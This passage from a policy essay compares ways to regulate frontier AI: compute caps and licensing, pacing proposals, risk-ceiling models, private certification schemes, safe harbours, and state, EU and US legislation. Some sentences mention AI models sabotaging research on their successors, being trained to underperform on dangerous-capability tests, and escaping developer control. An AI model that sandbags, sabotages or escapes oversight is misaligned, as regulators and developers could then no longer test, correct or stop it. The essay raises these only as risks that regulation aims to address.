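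Under Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, the total includes preparing the data, training the model and fine-tuning it afterwards. If a company trains a small model on a larger model's answers, the larger model's training counts too, so the company couldn't get round the cap by making a smaller copy of a forbidden model. Discarded trial versions don't count.

Below the caps, companies would need a licence that depended on the system's autonomy (acting without much supervision), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (matching human experts). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

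| System | What the developer needs before training | What it needs before release |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one, such as a self-driving car | Nothing | Depends on the risk and use |
| Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case guaranteeing a low risk of major harm, and features such as an off-switch that nobody can remove |
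| Above either cap | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Aguirre expects licensing to take years; the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force. In the meantime, he would have legislators make everyone who creates or operates a system strong in all three properties strictly liable for the harm it causes. As in Weil's scheme, a victim could collect the full amount from any one of them. A developer could return to ordinary negligence rules through a safe harbour, for instance by showing that its system was narrow or used no more than a tenth of the computation the caps allow. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases, and courts could order dangerous work to stop.

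Personal penalties such as prison avoid one weakness of ordinary damages, which is that a company can't pay more than it owns. But they would not apply to an executive who was careful but overconfident. Liability also might not come faster than the caps, since it needs new legislation, whereas Aguirre's timetable begins with the US executive branch asking companies to halt any training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. Aguirre treats liability as a temporary measure and says it is ultimately not the right way to prevent large-scale harm.

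When Aguirre published the plan, its cap on total computation was higher than any model had reached. Companies have since caught up with it. Epoch AI, a research institute, finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year. It lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about half the cap. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong post, estimates a higher total for a 2026 model. A comment on another LessWrong post, *My picture of the present in AI*, gives a similar total for models of that class and estimates the speed of a large group of chips.

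| System | Estimated computation | Compared with Aguirre's cap |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Half |
| A 2026 frontier model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.3 times |
| A projected 2028 model | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 20 times |
| A 300-megawatt cluster of chips | 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second | 4 times |

The figures for 2026 and 2028 are outsiders' estimates, and the 2026 figure is so close to the cap that the true value could be on either side. If the estimate is right, the cap would forbid a model that already exists, and governments would have to withdraw the model or raise the cap. The last row is less of a problem than it looks, because Aguirre counts only computation that could affect a given output. A company could probably still use a whole cluster to serve many unrelated customers, but it might not be able to run an equally large team of agents that work together.

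Like any limit on computation, the caps would have to fall as methods improved. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same rate held for the most capable models, an ability that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today would need about 6 × 10²⁵ in three years. Aguirre accepts that at that rate a limit on computation would not be useful for long.

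### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Many people at the AI companies want governments to be able to slow development without banning it. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, they published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

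The statement's signatories mainly worry that AI systems will begin to automate AI research and improve faster than people can understand or control them. According to the text in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and no tools exist for slowing everyone together. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

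The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that those he had spoken to didn't want a pause. The letter is therefore weak support for a ban. It is better evidence for the fourth premise, because people inside competing companies are saying that competition stops them from being as careful as they might need to be. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said after the break-in that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

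In September, the legislators who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws went further, saying in a letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026) that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They called on the companies to work together on it.

### Four ways to slow down

The week after the employees' letter, the forecasting group that had estimated the effect of Anthropic's delay published tentative proposals for American rules. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* lists four options:

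| Option | Example | A main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Companies must use all their computing power to serve customers | They could stockpile training data for later |
| Minimum compute shares | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes at the earlier, less dangerous stages |
| Lag | Only models at least nine months old may help with AI research | Auditors must recognise what counts as AI research |
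| Risk ceiling | Each company may create at most a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month | Everything depends on the assessors' judgment |

The group would use a pause as a stopgap, then move to either the minimum shares or the lag, and adopt the risk ceiling once outside assessors were ready.

The publication requirement is meant to discourage companies from using the minimum shares to improve their models. Auditors would find it hard to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, because much of the work does both. If a company has to publish whatever it does with the 25%, it gains little by using it to improve its models, since its rivals get the results too. But the company may then keep its best methods out of its safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful.

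The lag resembles Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research, but it lasts nine months and applies to everyone. It would also delay when a model could sabotage the research that produces its successor.

The AI Futures Project considers a good risk ceiling the best of the four options, because it rewards companies for being safe as well as for moving slowly. A company could stay under the ceiling by choosing a safer but less efficient design, or by withdrawing a model it had caught misbehaving. The proposed ceiling is still extremely high compared with American aviation rules, which allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, even though an aircraft crash doesn't threaten humanity. The group also warns that companies would pressure the assessors, and that a hostile government could misuse such subjective judgments.

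It would start aggressive pacing no later than when AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030, and some members would start pacing now.

### What a year of delay could achieve

A government that slows development probably wants to keep the danger low without letting a rival country take the lead. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models whether it could promise both a ceiling on the monthly risk and a delay of no more than 12 months. In the model, the monthly danger is

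(*h* + *kv*) / 2ⁿ

where *h* is the danger of operating the current model, *v* is how fast models are improving, *k* is the danger that each unit of improvement adds, and *n* is how many times safety research has halved the danger. Slower development spreads the same improvement over more months, so the danger from *k* adds up to the same total, while the danger from *h* lasts longer. A slowdown therefore helps mainly through the safety research that companies do in the extra time.

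The scenario starts when AI has fully automated software engineering. If development continues at full speed, AI surpasses top human experts at nearly everything 18 months later, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Under one alternative, the developer first spends 12 months using all its computing power for safety research, then follows the original 18-month path. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so this path requires only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the developer keeps using the rest for safety research.

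This policy reduces the chance of catastrophe to 8%. Customers get no service for 30 months, and over five years they lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have had. Gan doesn't weigh that loss against the lower risk, but anyone who believed the 75% figure would surely accept the loss.

However, these inputs are judgments rather than measurements. The 75% (which Gan also used in the racing model), the 18 months and the 12-month limit all come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The same example assumes that good regulation would reduce the risk to 40%, and Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a simple one-year pause would have that effect. The model therefore assumes that safety research works fairly well, so its results aren't evidence that such research does.

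If safety research is less productive than this, the two promises soon conflict:

| Productivity compared with the assumption | Can the government keep both promises? |
|---|---|
| 100% | Yes, and the cheapest policy Gan considers costs 4.1% of five-year services and leaves an 8% risk |
| 69% | Yes, with the policy that costs 13% and leaves an 8% risk |
| Between 57% and 69% | Unknown |
| 50% | No; Gan's version of the ceiling would need a 25-month delay |
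| 25% | No; it would need a 52-month delay |

The 57% is the share of the available time that safety research would need. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so research has to halve the danger nearly six times. At the assumed productivity, each halving takes at least 2.9 months, which adds up to about 17 of the 30 months available.

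If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down could do harm because companies would spend more time operating dangerous models. In that case, the minimum compute shares would raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, and a long lag would raise it by about 17. The policy also relies on early research protecting later models. If half of that knowledge stopped being useful as models improved, the policy would need safety research to be more productive than the scenario assumes. This quantifies Ball's objection that people may have to build much of a dangerous system to learn how to control it.

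A monthly ceiling also limits total risk less than it seems to. If companies reached Gan's ceiling in each of the 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly more than at full speed. The risk in the simulations is much lower because the danger stays well below the ceiling for most of that time.

### What exactly would the law forbid?

Ball thinks any legal definition of superintelligence would cover systems that people want. A future model might solve the open problems in mathematics and reason about law better than any lawyer without threatening humanity. Ball expects that in practice lawmakers would just ban whatever model was two generations ahead.

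*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* takes nuclear treaties as its model. These treaties use quantities that inspectors can measure, such as 8 kg of plutonium, or missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. For AI, the essay offers as illustrations thresholds such as the ability to copy itself without help or to deceive people systematically. According to the essay, if specialists don't work out such definitions, politicians would probably fall back on compute caps and company lawyers would find ways round them, much as multinationals avoid tax.

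But a developer can test for an ability only after training a model that might have it, and by then the dangerous system may already exist. A company could also train a model to do badly on the tests, although the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this. A compute cap avoids both problems, because a company knows roughly how large a training run will be before starting it. However, the amount of computation is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model will be.

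It therefore makes sense to use computation to decide which models need examining, and tests to decide what happens to them. Aguirre's plan combines the two in a similar way. Tegmark argues that the law needn't define superintelligence if companies must show they can control their models. That removes the need to foresee every kind of failure, but an official still has to decide which models need such proof and how much proof is enough.

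The penalty for breaking a ban matters as much as the definition of what is banned. The EU's AI Act prohibits selling or using certain kinds of AI system, but not developing them, and it enforces those prohibitions with fines. A company competing for a $1 trillion prize might treat a fine as a business expense, so regulators would need the power to stop a training run for a ban to be effective.

### What if development moves abroad?

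A company barred from training a model in one country could try to train it in another, but the need for huge numbers of specialised chips makes moving harder. Aguirre notes that one company, ASML, makes the machines that etch these chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the great majority of them. The countries that host such companies could require the chips to have built-in controls.

For example, a chip could prove roughly where it was by using a secret key to answer a message. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 km from the sender. Chips could also block connections to unapproved chips, or stop working unless a regulator kept renewing their permission.

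These controls wouldn't cover chips China makes for itself, but China seems to be well behind in computing power. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, though one data centre is only a rough guide to a whole country's computing power.

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months. It estimates that China would need longer, about a year, to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and methods. Slowing American development would therefore slow China's too. American companies are also bad at protecting their models from foreign governments, so racing ahead might give China better models to steal.

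By these estimates, the United States could slow AI development on its own for about a year. Gan's model uses this limit, and finds that a year is too short if safety research is half as productive as the scenario assumes. The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could extend the slowdown to years or even decades.

Ball doubts that governments would cooperate on a ban. Tegmark thinks China would, because the Communist Party would never let a company build something that could overthrow it. His evidence includes a story from Elon Musk, who says he warned Chinese officials of this risk in 2023, shortly before China issued AI regulations. A second-hand anecdote is weak evidence, but it's plausible that a government so concerned with control would see the danger.

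Yudkowsky and Soares would enforce their ban by treaty and, as a last resort, with military force against a country that insists on going ahead. They argue that if the major powers made clear that they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their survival, even a leader who disagreed would probably not try. They point to the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 and to more than eighty years without a large-scale nuclear war.

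The nuclear precedent is less encouraging than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. North Korea built a bomb despite international law, and the world survived because a country can own nuclear weapons without using them. If, as they argue, nobody could safely own a superintelligence, their treaty would have to stop every attempt to build one.

Inspectors would also have to find chips that a country had hidden. The AI Futures Project recommends working now on hardware that can verify how data centres use their chips, since an agreement between countries needs stronger checks than domestic rules do. It also warns that a long agreement could leave a large stock of chips not being used to develop AI. If the agreement then collapsed, companies could start using them all for AI development at once, and AI might advance very fast.

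## What speaks against direct regulation, and do mixed schemes answer it?

Caps, licences and risk ceilings need officials who can judge how dangerous a model is and keep the rules up to date. Critics doubt that governments can do either. They also expect lobbyists to distort the rules, and they point to nuclear power as a useful technology that strict rules held back. Some would have private inspectors do most of the work under government supervision.

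### Who knows enough to write the rules?

Developers know more about their models than officials do, which favours liability in Shavell's theory. Weil adds that people disagree deeply about how dangerous AI is. A legislature has to decide how strict to be before anyone has been hurt, so the disagreement may produce no rule, or one that is much too weak or too strict. A licensing office faces the same argument over every model, whereas a court deals with an injury that has already happened.

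Governments also struggle to hire people who could close the gap. Winter and Bullock (2026) note in *Radical Optionality* that private pay for AI specialists can be orders of magnitude higher than a government salary.

Liability avoids the problem only for ordinary harms. Punitive damages and insurance premiums for a catastrophe that hasn't happened depend on the same disputed estimates. Weil replies that a jury judges later and so has better evidence, but this is true only if there has been a near miss to learn from.

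Officials may also be more capable than the objection implies. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, opposes a central regulator but accepts that the British and American AI safety institutes have, by most accounts, hired able staff. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, describe a Chinese standard with precise technical tests. A chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and may refuse at most 5% of those it should answer. But nobody has an equally simple test for whether a model could escape its developer's control.

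### How quickly do rules go out of date?

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model, built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock point out that even if the bill had become law, California would have needed a new one to cover DeepSeek's model.

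Ball mentions that many existing thresholds would also have missed reasoning models, which gain much of their ability from extra training after the main run. Ball would therefore regulate companies instead of individual models, so that the rules cover everything a frontier developer builds, including models it uses only internally.

Legislators can also let an agency update the definitions, as Winter and Bullock recommend. This gives unelected officials more power and deprives small companies of the assurance that a fixed threshold provides. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, is a compromise. Officials would have to review its thresholds for computation, revenue and spending at least every two years, but they could raise them, not lower them. This would stop the law from gradually spreading to smaller companies, but it would do nothing about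 a company that built a dangerous model cheaply enough to stay below the thresholds.

### Capture by AI companies, and by everyone else

Regulatory capture means that an agency comes to serve the interests of the companies it regulates. It can happen without bribery, because officials who depend on a company's engineers to explain a technology may come to see it as the engineers do.

Ball worries more about lobbying by other industries. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies may all lose business to AI, and a single regulator with broad powers would give them one place to lobby. They might ask, for instance, that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with the profession's work. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly.

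Money and trust are further problems. The federal bureau that enforces limits on chip exports has support from both parties, but according to Ball it lacks the funding and computer systems to do the job properly. Companies may hesitate to share secrets with an agency that could use them in an enforcement case.

Ball conceded in the debate with Tegmark that a narrow mandate would be less of a worry. The commission in the private scheme described below could consider only certain harms and would have no general power to make rules, and a legislature could restrict a central regulator in the same way. The AI companies themselves could still capture such a regulator, because officials depend on them most when dealing with catastrophic risk.

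### Why do more than the rule requires?

Weil argues that companies that comply with a rule have little reason to do more than it requires. In a Lawfare article, Weil made the same complaint about SB 1047, which held developers liable only if they failed to take precautions listed in the law.

The objection is strong against rules that prescribe particular precautions but weaker against a risk ceiling, because a company that finds a cheaper way to stay below the ceiling can keep the savings. The company still gains nothing from reducing the risk any further.

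Most liability has the same weakness, because by Weil's own account only strict liability rewards the search for new precautions. The comparison is therefore between existing kinds of regulation and a kind of liability that reformers hope to introduce.

### What happened to nuclear power

Weil's example of overregulation is nuclear energy, where rules that Congress strengthened in 1974 have, in Weil's view, almost entirely stifled new development. Yet nuclear power has proved much safer than coal or gas and about as safe as wind and solar. Winter and Bullock think hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that cheaper nuclear power could have prevented. Regulation wasn't the only obstacle to new reactors, since high interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand also made them a poor investment.

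Engineers know how to make a reactor safe, so strict nuclear rules at least achieved safety. Weil says that no set of rules would make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, short of a global ban on systems above some level of ability. Strict AI rules could therefore have the same drawbacks as the nuclear rules without achieving safety.

That is a good argument against relying on safety standards for the most capable systems but a poor one against limits, because a company that faces liability doesn't know how to make such a system safe either. If the system is too dangerous, the company should respond to liability by not building it, which is also what a limit requires.

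Strict rules don't always suppress a technology. *Catastrophic Liability* gives the example of aviation software, where developers must document their work in detail and have outsiders check it. The paper argues that these rules helped innovation by making liability more predictable, but it doesn't measure the effect.

Lawsuits can suppress useful products too. Ball describes an insurance crisis in the 1980s, when vaccine makers, aircraft makers and day-care providers found liability insurance unaffordable or impossible to get. Congress set up a separate compensation programme to keep vaccines on the market. About 85% of the programme's money reaches victims, compared with roughly half in ordinary injury cases.

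### Ball's private alternative

Ball thinks lawsuits are a particularly bad way to deal with the misuse of AI. If someone commits fraud by telephone, the victims can't sue the phone company. Ball expects AI to be just as basic to the economy and fears that making developers pay for everything people do with it would leave few developers. Victims would also tend to sue whichever company had the most money. If an AI agent from a small start-up did harm, for example, they might sue the large company whose model it used.

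The comparison with telephones is imperfect because a phone company can't easily prevent fraud, while an AI developer can train its model to refuse and can watch for suspicious use. Ball includes monitoring among the tasks for which only developers can take the main responsibility, and agrees that they must bear some of the cost of misuse.

The proposed scheme would work like this:

1. A legislature creates a commission, which licenses private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the AI industry.
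2. Each private body publishes its own safety and security standards.
3. A developer can apply to one of these bodies for certification, or stay out and face ordinary lawsuits.
4. The body audits each certified developer once a year.
5. While the certificate lasts, victims can't bring tort claims against the developer for harm caused by users who misuse its models.
6. The developer loses this protection if it breaks the standards, or if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
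7. The commission audits the private bodies and can revoke their licences. If it does, every developer that the body certified loses its protection.

A safe harbour is a rule that reduces or removes liability for companies that meet stated conditions. Ball's version wouldn't cover a developer's own accidents, such as a model that escapes during testing and defrauds people. It therefore wouldn't have protected OpenAI from tort claims over the break-in at Hugging Face. Companies could also still face claims under other statutes, such as consumer-protection laws.

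### Making private regulation compulsory

Hadfield and Clark designed regulatory markets, one of Ball's main inspirations, to solve two problems together. Governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules, but if they leave the details to industry, nobody accountable to voters decides how much risk is acceptable. Under an international standard on managing AI, for example, companies are supposed to set objectives such as fairness, but each company works out for itself what that means.

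Under their scheme, the government would set the required outcome and developers would have to hire a licensed private regulator to achieve it. Suppose the aim is to stop AI models from helping terrorists make biological weapons. The government announces a date by which every frontier developer must hire a licensed testing company. A group of experts licenses only testers whose work justifies high confidence that a model wouldn't give terrorists significant help. The testers compete for customers, and the experts keep checking the testers' work.

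| | Ball | Hadfield and Clark |
|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | No | Yes |
| Who decides what is safe enough? | Mainly the private bodies | The government |
| What do private bodies compete on? | Price, methods and standards | Price and methods, but not the outcome |
| What do developers get in return? | Protection from tort claims over misuse | Permission to operate |
| What happens to a lax private body? | It loses its licence, and its customers lose their protection | The government restricts, suspends or revokes its licence |

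Regulatory markets answer the objection that rules go out of date fairly well. The law can keep the same aim while private regulators change their testing methods, and they can profit from inventing better ones. But the government still has to know enough to judge these regulators. With self-driving cars, officials can compare regulators by counting accidents. With no AI catastrophes to count, the expert group has to understand the tests well enough to know whether they would detect the danger.

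The market for private regulators may also be too small. Hadfield and Clark warn that competition would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies developed a particular kind of AI. If three private regulators divided five frontier developers among them, they would average fewer than two customers each, and losing one might cost a regulator half its income.

(Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such a scheme would regulate. Ball wrote the private-governance paper while a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI.)

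### How a safe harbour can reduce safety

Once a company is fully protected from liability, it saves nothing in damages by exceeding the safety standard. Suppose there is a 10% chance that users will misuse a certified model and do $100 million of damage. A new safeguard would cost the developer $1 million and reduce the chance to 7%. It is worth having because it would prevent $3 million of expected harm. The table shows payments in millions of dollars, using made-up chances of victims winning in court.

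| Legal rule | Chance that victims win | Expected payments without the safeguard | Expected payments with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 100% | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Negligence, with an unpredictable court | 40% | 4 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Certified developer with a rebuttable presumption | 15% | 1.5 | 1.05 | 0.45 |
| Certified developer with full protection | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The developer would buy the safeguard under strict liability or negligence, but not under full protection. The private body could add the safeguard to its standard later, though it would first have to learn that the safeguard existed.

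The private bodies could also compete by being lenient, because the companies they inspect choose and pay them. Hadfield and Clark cite the credit-rating agencies, which gave high ratings to bad investments before the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies were protected from liability for their mistakes, and no government body formally oversaw them. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a June 2026 draft of the FRONTIER Act would have protected AI verifiers from liability too.

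Even a nonprofit has difficulty staying independent of AI companies. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free. *Both eyes open (2023)*, which models regulatory markets mathematically, raises the possibility that AI companies would buy the start-ups meant to regulate them.

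Ball would guard against leniency with a rule that if a body loses its licence, all its customers lose their protection. A careful company would then avoid a lax body, in case another of the body's customers caused a disaster. But the threat might not be credible. If one body had certified most of the industry, revoking its licence would punish careful companies along with the careless one, so the commission might hesitate.

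The U.S. House of Representatives bill puts more of the pressure on the verifier. Officials would have to revoke its licence if models it had verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate solution that the developer ignored. The verifier's safest course would therefore be to report faults. But revoking a licence after a catastrophe, like making a company pay damages, comes too late to prevent it. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more power to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

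### Weaker forms of protection

Ball suggests a rebuttable presumption as an alternative to full protection. Courts would assume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, but a victim could still win by proving otherwise. In the example above, adding the safeguard would save the developer $0.45 million, which is less than the safeguard costs, but the developer would still adopt one that cost $0.3 million. The saving would be larger if the safeguard also made the presumption harder to rebut.

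A commenter on Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, objected to an earlier version of the idea on the grounds that companies can already use their compliance with industry standards as evidence of reasonable care. The commenter argued that automatic protection would therefore move the law in companies' favour and couldn't fairly be called a compromise.

Legislators have considered protections of different strengths. According to the law firm Pillsbury, an early version of California's SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence in injury and property cases unless their intentional misconduct caused the harm. That is broader than Ball's version, which would not protect developers who were grossly negligent. A draft bill in Ohio would create a rebuttable presumption, according to Citizen Portal.

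Ball also suggests limiting full protection to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million of property damage. Developers would still face lawsuits over the worst incidents they could afford to pay for. But protecting them in smaller incidents would conflict with Weil's scheme, which depends on lawsuits over small harms that reveal a larger danger. If a terrorist used an AI model in a failed attack that injured ten people, the victims couldn't sue a certified developer, so no court could add punitive damages for the catastrophe that nearly happened.

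A voluntary scheme has to offer some protection from liability, or developers have little reason to join. An article in The Dispatch points out that such a scheme therefore depends on the courts being unpredictable, since a developer that knew it would win in court wouldn't pay for certification. A compulsory scheme, like the one Hadfield and Clark propose, avoids this problem because a legislature that requires certification doesn't need to offer immunity in return.

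### Building capacity now and regulating later

Both private schemes depend on a government office that can recognise a bad inspector. Winter and Bullock conclude that private governance can't replace a capable government and that governments should start building that capability immediately. They call their strategy "radical optionality" because it is meant to leave governments with as many options as possible.

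One proposal would avoid heavy restrictions for now. Developers would report test results and security measures to a federal office. They would also publish their safety policies, and auditors would check that developers followed them. The law would protect employees who reported serious dangers. Governments would also hire many more experts, test models themselves and help companies guard against foreign spies.

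Most of the cost of direct regulation would fall on taxpayers. Winter and Bullock say that an abandoned American reporting rule would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. They argue that governments should spend almost without limit, because a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing is still worthwhile if it might improve the outcome of a change as large as the Industrial Revolution.

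The heavier rules could come too late. Winter and Bullock agree that building capacity takes years, so they want to start before the danger is clear. Suppose a government needs three years to hire experts and set up secure testing, and another year to pass a law and write the rules. If the experts and testing were in place before a clear warning came, the wait after it would fall from four years to one.

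One year might still be too long. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act today, officials would have up to 180 days to write the licensing rules. The largest developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. The requirement might not take effect until mid-2028, and Lifland's group expects AI to be able to take over AI research by then.

Winter and Bullock's own evidence also counts against waiting. They oppose a broad federal ban on state AI laws partly because Congress passes so few laws (27 in 2023) that it might never replace or reverse the ban. A strategy that leaves the main restrictions for later relies on Congress to act quickly in an emergency.

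They also don't want to expand the president's emergency powers, because a government could abuse them. They think this has already happened in the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, where officials used such powers to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. The concern is reasonable, but without expanded powers, a well-informed agency might see that a training run was dangerous and have no legal authority to stop it.

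A conditional rule could fill the gap. Winter and Bullock mention rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs, such as a model passing a test for a dangerous ability. A legislature could pass such a rule now without immediately restricting companies. Anthropic's experience with its own thresholds suggests that the main difficulty would be telling when a model had met the condition. The testing capacity that Winter and Bullock want to build would help with that, so there is a good case for funding it even if a government also regulates now.

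## Which approach have lawmakers taken?

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws aimed at frontier developers. Members of the US Congress have introduced many bills, but none had become law by early December 2026. The table sorts the main measures by how they work. The FRONTIER Act appears twice because it uses two mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Law or bill | Who is covered | Duty or power | Highest penalty | Status in December 2026 |
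|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | California's SB 53 | Mainly developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a safety plan; report serious incidents | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| Disclosure | New York's RAISE Act | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Starts in January 2027 |
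| Required safety measures | EU AI Act | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | Test models, reduce serious risks, protect weights, report incidents | 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Required safety measures | FRONTIER Act | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier | $1 million per violation per day | In House committees |
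| Liability | EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of defective products, including software | Compensate injured people, careless or not | Compensation, with no cap | Covers products sold after 9 December 2026 |
| Liability | Hawley–Murphy bill | Developers and operators of AI agents | Answer for hacking by the agents | Damages and criminal penalties | Introduced in the Senate |
| Liability | CLAIM Act | AI developers | Face easier lawsuits from third parties | Damages | Draft |
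| Power to stop a model | FRONTIER Act | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Obey suspension orders from the Commerce Department | $10 million per violation per day; prosecution if wilful | In House committees |
| Power to stop a model | AI Kill Switch Act | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from systems that cost over $100 million in computing to develop | Be able to shut systems down, and do so if ordered | $20 million a day | In a House committee |

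### The state laws

California first tried a stronger bill, SB 1047, which its governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and forbidden them to release one that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. For a first violation that caused serious harm, a company could have been fined up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and for later ones up to 30%. Because the bill set a $100 million threshold for training costs, the maximum fine would always have been above $10 million.

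SB 53, which the governor signed a year later, mostly requires disclosure. According to Center Forward (2026), developers must publish risk assessments and safety disclosures and report incidents, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. Each large developer writes its own safety plan. Following such a plan used to be voluntary, but the state can now fine developers that don't.

But the company can still change the promise. If it makes a material change to its plan, it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and the law didn't prevent this.

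New York's law is similar. From January, large developers must follow strict protocols to stop users from making biological weapons or autonomous hacking tools, and must audit these efforts every year, according to *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws*. In negotiations with the governor, the legislature cut the fines to a tenth of what it had originally approved.

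Illinois has since enacted SB 315, which goes further by requiring independent third-party audits. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* identifies this requirement as the law's main difference from the other two.

The fines are tiny compared with what these companies earn. OpenAI's finance chief said in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion. California's maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, is 0.005% of that. A fine that small would not affect a developer's decision about whether to spend $0.4 billion on a precaution, as in the earlier examples.

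The laws may still affect companies in other ways. Regulators and journalists can compare a company's published plan with what it does, and a plaintiff can cite a violation of a safety statute as evidence of negligence. But California's suit against OpenAI relies on older laws.

### Europe's safety duties and its new liability rules

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Meta declined to sign it in 2025, so it has to show compliance another way.

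The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, examine a model and order the developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum. A fine that size would justify spending $400 million on a precaution the Act required, provided the company thought it had at least a two in three chance of paying the fine if it skipped the precaution.

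The EU abandoned one liability proposal and adopted another. The Commission proposed the first, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 to help victims who sued for negligence. It would have let courts order companies to hand over evidence about high-risk systems, and sometimes presume that a company's carelessness had caused what its AI system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so negligence claims still depend on each country's law.

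The revised Product Liability Directive is stricter because a victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. It states that software, including AI, is a product. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the injury. This greatly reduces the problem of proof that van der Merwe and colleagues describe.

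The directive has gaps for frontier AI. Only individuals can claim, so the hospital in the worm example couldn't use it, although an injured patient could. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as those from fraud. In most cases, a developer also isn't liable if scientific knowledge when the product went on sale wouldn't have allowed anyone to discover the defect. That defence could matter a great deal for AI models, because developers often can't explain or predict their models' behaviour.

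### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Under the draft, federally licensed independent bodies would have audited large developers twice a year, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have had to refer the matter to the Attorney General. The main duties would have expired after three years.

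The draft drew objections from several sides. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. NetChoice, a technology industry group, warned that the audits could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

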